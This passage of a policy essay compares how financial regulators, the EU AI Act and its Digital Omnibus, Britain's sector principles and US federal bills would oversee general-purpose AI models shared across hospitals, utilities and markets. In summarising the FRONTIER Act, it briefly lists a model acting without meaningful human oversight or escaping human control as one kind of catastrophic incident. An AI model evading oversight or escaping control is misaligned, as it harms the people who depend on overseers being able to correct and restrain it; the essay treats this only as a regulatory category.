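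Financial authorities have studied this dependence more than most other regulators have. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the authorities of major economies, warned in 2024 that relying on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more fragile. A year later it found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use. Some authorities can inspect suppliers directly. Since January 2025 a European law on digital resilience has let financial supervisors oversee technology companies they designate as critical, and American bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

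These powers would help an examiner get records that a NERC auditor could not. But they concern the financial system, so an examiner might find a weakness that mattered little to banks and never learn that hospitals depended on the same model. Checking that a service stays online and resists hackers also shows little about whether its answers are safe.

### The European Union's duties on developers

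Evidence about a product built on a general-purpose model is split between two companies, so a regulator may need evidence from both. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, when it changed the model, and which faults other customers reported. The company using the model knows what the limiter blocks and whether its assumptions fit the local grid, patients or market.

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation and explain a model's abilities and limitations to those companies. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus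 Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses will apply later than lawmakers planned, partly because the necessary technical standards were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for uses such as critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

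Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation, but lawmakers left machinery mostly to its own safety law. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed treating medical devices the same way in a separate package (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The Omnibus instead lets the Commission remove particular duties where the law on a product already gives equal protection. The Commission's deadline for specifying these cases is August 2027 according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, but August 2028 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

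The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether many products count as high-risk. AI that only improves performance or convenience no longer qualifies, but Orrick explains that a system still does if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A company should therefore not be able to escape the duties for high-risk systems just by describing its redispatch system as a way to save money.

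Products on the market before these dates can largely avoid the new duties until their makers change the products significantly. A company could release a diagnostic program in July 2028 and keep the same model for years. Any evidence the company had collected would still apply to the unchanged model, but the exemption would also reward the company for avoiding improvements that might trigger the full duties.

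Under this system, the AI Office can obtain the developer's evidence by requesting documents and inspecting premises. The medical device's manufacturer holds the evidence about its product and shows it to a notified body, the organisation that assesses devices before sale. The manufacturer also receives the developer's explanation of the model, so it is well placed to combine that explanation with its own evidence. The system does not require proof, but the Commission must now request technical standards that serve both the AI Act and the laws on particular products, and those standards could accept a machine-checkable proof about a limiter as evidence.

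Responsibility is still divided when a product goes wrong. The AI Office normally supervises a product that a developer builds on its own model, but a national authority supervises a similar product that another company builds on the same model. National authorities also keep responsibility for financial institutions. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a product under the Office's exclusive supervision, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A developer that releases a new model every three months may have replaced the faulty one by then.

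### Britain's common principles

In 2023 the British government chose to rely on existing regulators instead of creating one for AI. It asked them to apply five nonbinding principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The medicines regulator would interpret these for medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority for trading firms, and Ofgem for energy companies.

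The safety principle lets each regulator write requirements that suit its industry. Ofgem could demand a proof about power flows while the medicines regulator asked for clinical trials, and both could fairly claim to apply the principle. But Ofgem could also accept a test log for a system when a proof would be easy to produce, and nobody would have a clear reason under the principle to object.

A forum for coordinating digital regulation brings together the authorities for competition, communications, data protection and finance. It does not include the medicines regulator or Ofgem, so it is not an obvious place to notice a fault that affects both hospitals and power companies.

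Each British regulator would hold evidence from the companies it supervises. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and may learn a great deal about them, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers to give it access before release. A regulator might therefore need the developer's consent to see the Institute's findings. The government could improve this fairly easily by requiring developers to let the Institute share safety findings, in confidence, with any regulator that supervises companies using the model.

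### Federal proposals in the United States

According to PYMNTS, the White House's March 2026 framework recommended relying on existing regulators rather than a new federal body. It also recommended that states not regulate AI development, because it crosses state and national borders. If Congress followed both recommendations without adding duties for developers, few officials would have authority over a model before a regulated company used it.

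By June, members of Congress were considering such duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill covering developers of advanced models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would, for three years, override state laws on developing models, while states could still regulate how people use them. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that before President Trump changed course on overseeing these models, the draft's focus would have seemed out of step with the March framework.

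Members then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and give the largest companies the most duties. The top tier would include companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years.

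The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, which could see their unredacted records at any time. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations and receive reports of serious incidents. State attorneys general could also choose to receive reports. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

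"Verification" has a broader meaning in this bill than in proposals for verified AI. The organisation would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Like the FDA's standard, this weighs benefits against risks, so a developer could pass without a proof or numerical bound.

The bill would also do little about ordinary mistakes in a shared model. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if an incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release certain weapons, committing acts such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A faulty update that made a model overlook a dangerous drug combination in 200 hospitals could injure 20,000 patients and still not count as catastrophic,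 so the developer might not have to report it to the under secretary.

The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower it. If developers learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

The bill would leave sector regulators with most of their powers. States could not impose their own catastrophic-risk duties on developers, but they could still regulate how companies use AI, so New York could require a utility to prove that its limiter works. The FDA and FERC could keep enforcing ordinary safety rules. However, only the commerce secretary could restrict one of these models on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer might use that provision to challenge an emergency order from another federal agency.

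*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes a separate bill under discussion in the Senate that would require developers to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, which would largely determine who held the evidence. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

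### Could sector rules be enough?

A supporter of sector rules can argue that a model does physical or financial harm only when somebody connects it to another system. An AI cannot overload a power line unless a utility lets it issue commands, or overdose a patient unless a drug pump accepts its commands. A verified limiter at these connections can enforce an exact limit, and sector regulators already have the expertise and legal powers to require one.

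Duties on developers cannot set an equally exact limit, because nobody can write a specification for everything a general-purpose model might do. A new authority would have to rely mainly on tests, audits and the developer's own plans, and it might duplicate existing rules. Much of the EU's Omnibus sorts out overlaps between the AI Act and product safety laws, and companies still have to wait for the Commission to specify which duties it will drop.

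This argument is convincing for pumps, power lines and trading limits, but it covers only uses where a regulated company controls the connection. No hospital or device maker stands between a general chatbot and a person who asks it about chest pain. An investor's AI agent trades through a broker, but the broker can prove only that losses stay below a limit. If regulators act only where they can write an exact specification, they will leave out some of the most common uses.

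Sector rules also waste evidence. Suppose 500 hospitals each test the same version of a model on 1,000 cases and find no dangerous mistakes. By the 3/n rule, each hospital can conclude that the rate of such mistakes is below about three in 1,000. If the cases are independent and similar, the 500,000 results together support a rate below about six in a million. Only someone who can collect the results from every hospital can learn this, and the developer is usually best placed to collect them. The developer may also know that a broker has reported a fault in the same model, which no hospital could discover on its own.

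Limiters would not show how many companies depend on one model, even if every limiter worked perfectly. A utility can verify its limiter and have a safe fallback without knowing that the hospital it supplies and the neighbouring utility will lose the same AI at the same moment. If regulators check only one installation at a time, no company has to plan for this.

Governments therefore have good reason to add duties for developers, but these could be fairly narrow. They could require a developer to identify each version of its model, warn customers before changing it, and keep enough records for an investigator to reconstruct a failure. The developer could also report serious faults to one office, which would pass the reports to every regulator that oversees companies using the model. The nine reports in the earlier example would then reach someone who could connect them.

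That office would also need a list of which hospitals, brokers and utilities use which models, including models built into other companies' software. The FDA, the SEC and NERC could start compiling this list before Congress passes any law, because each can already request information from many of the companies it supervises.
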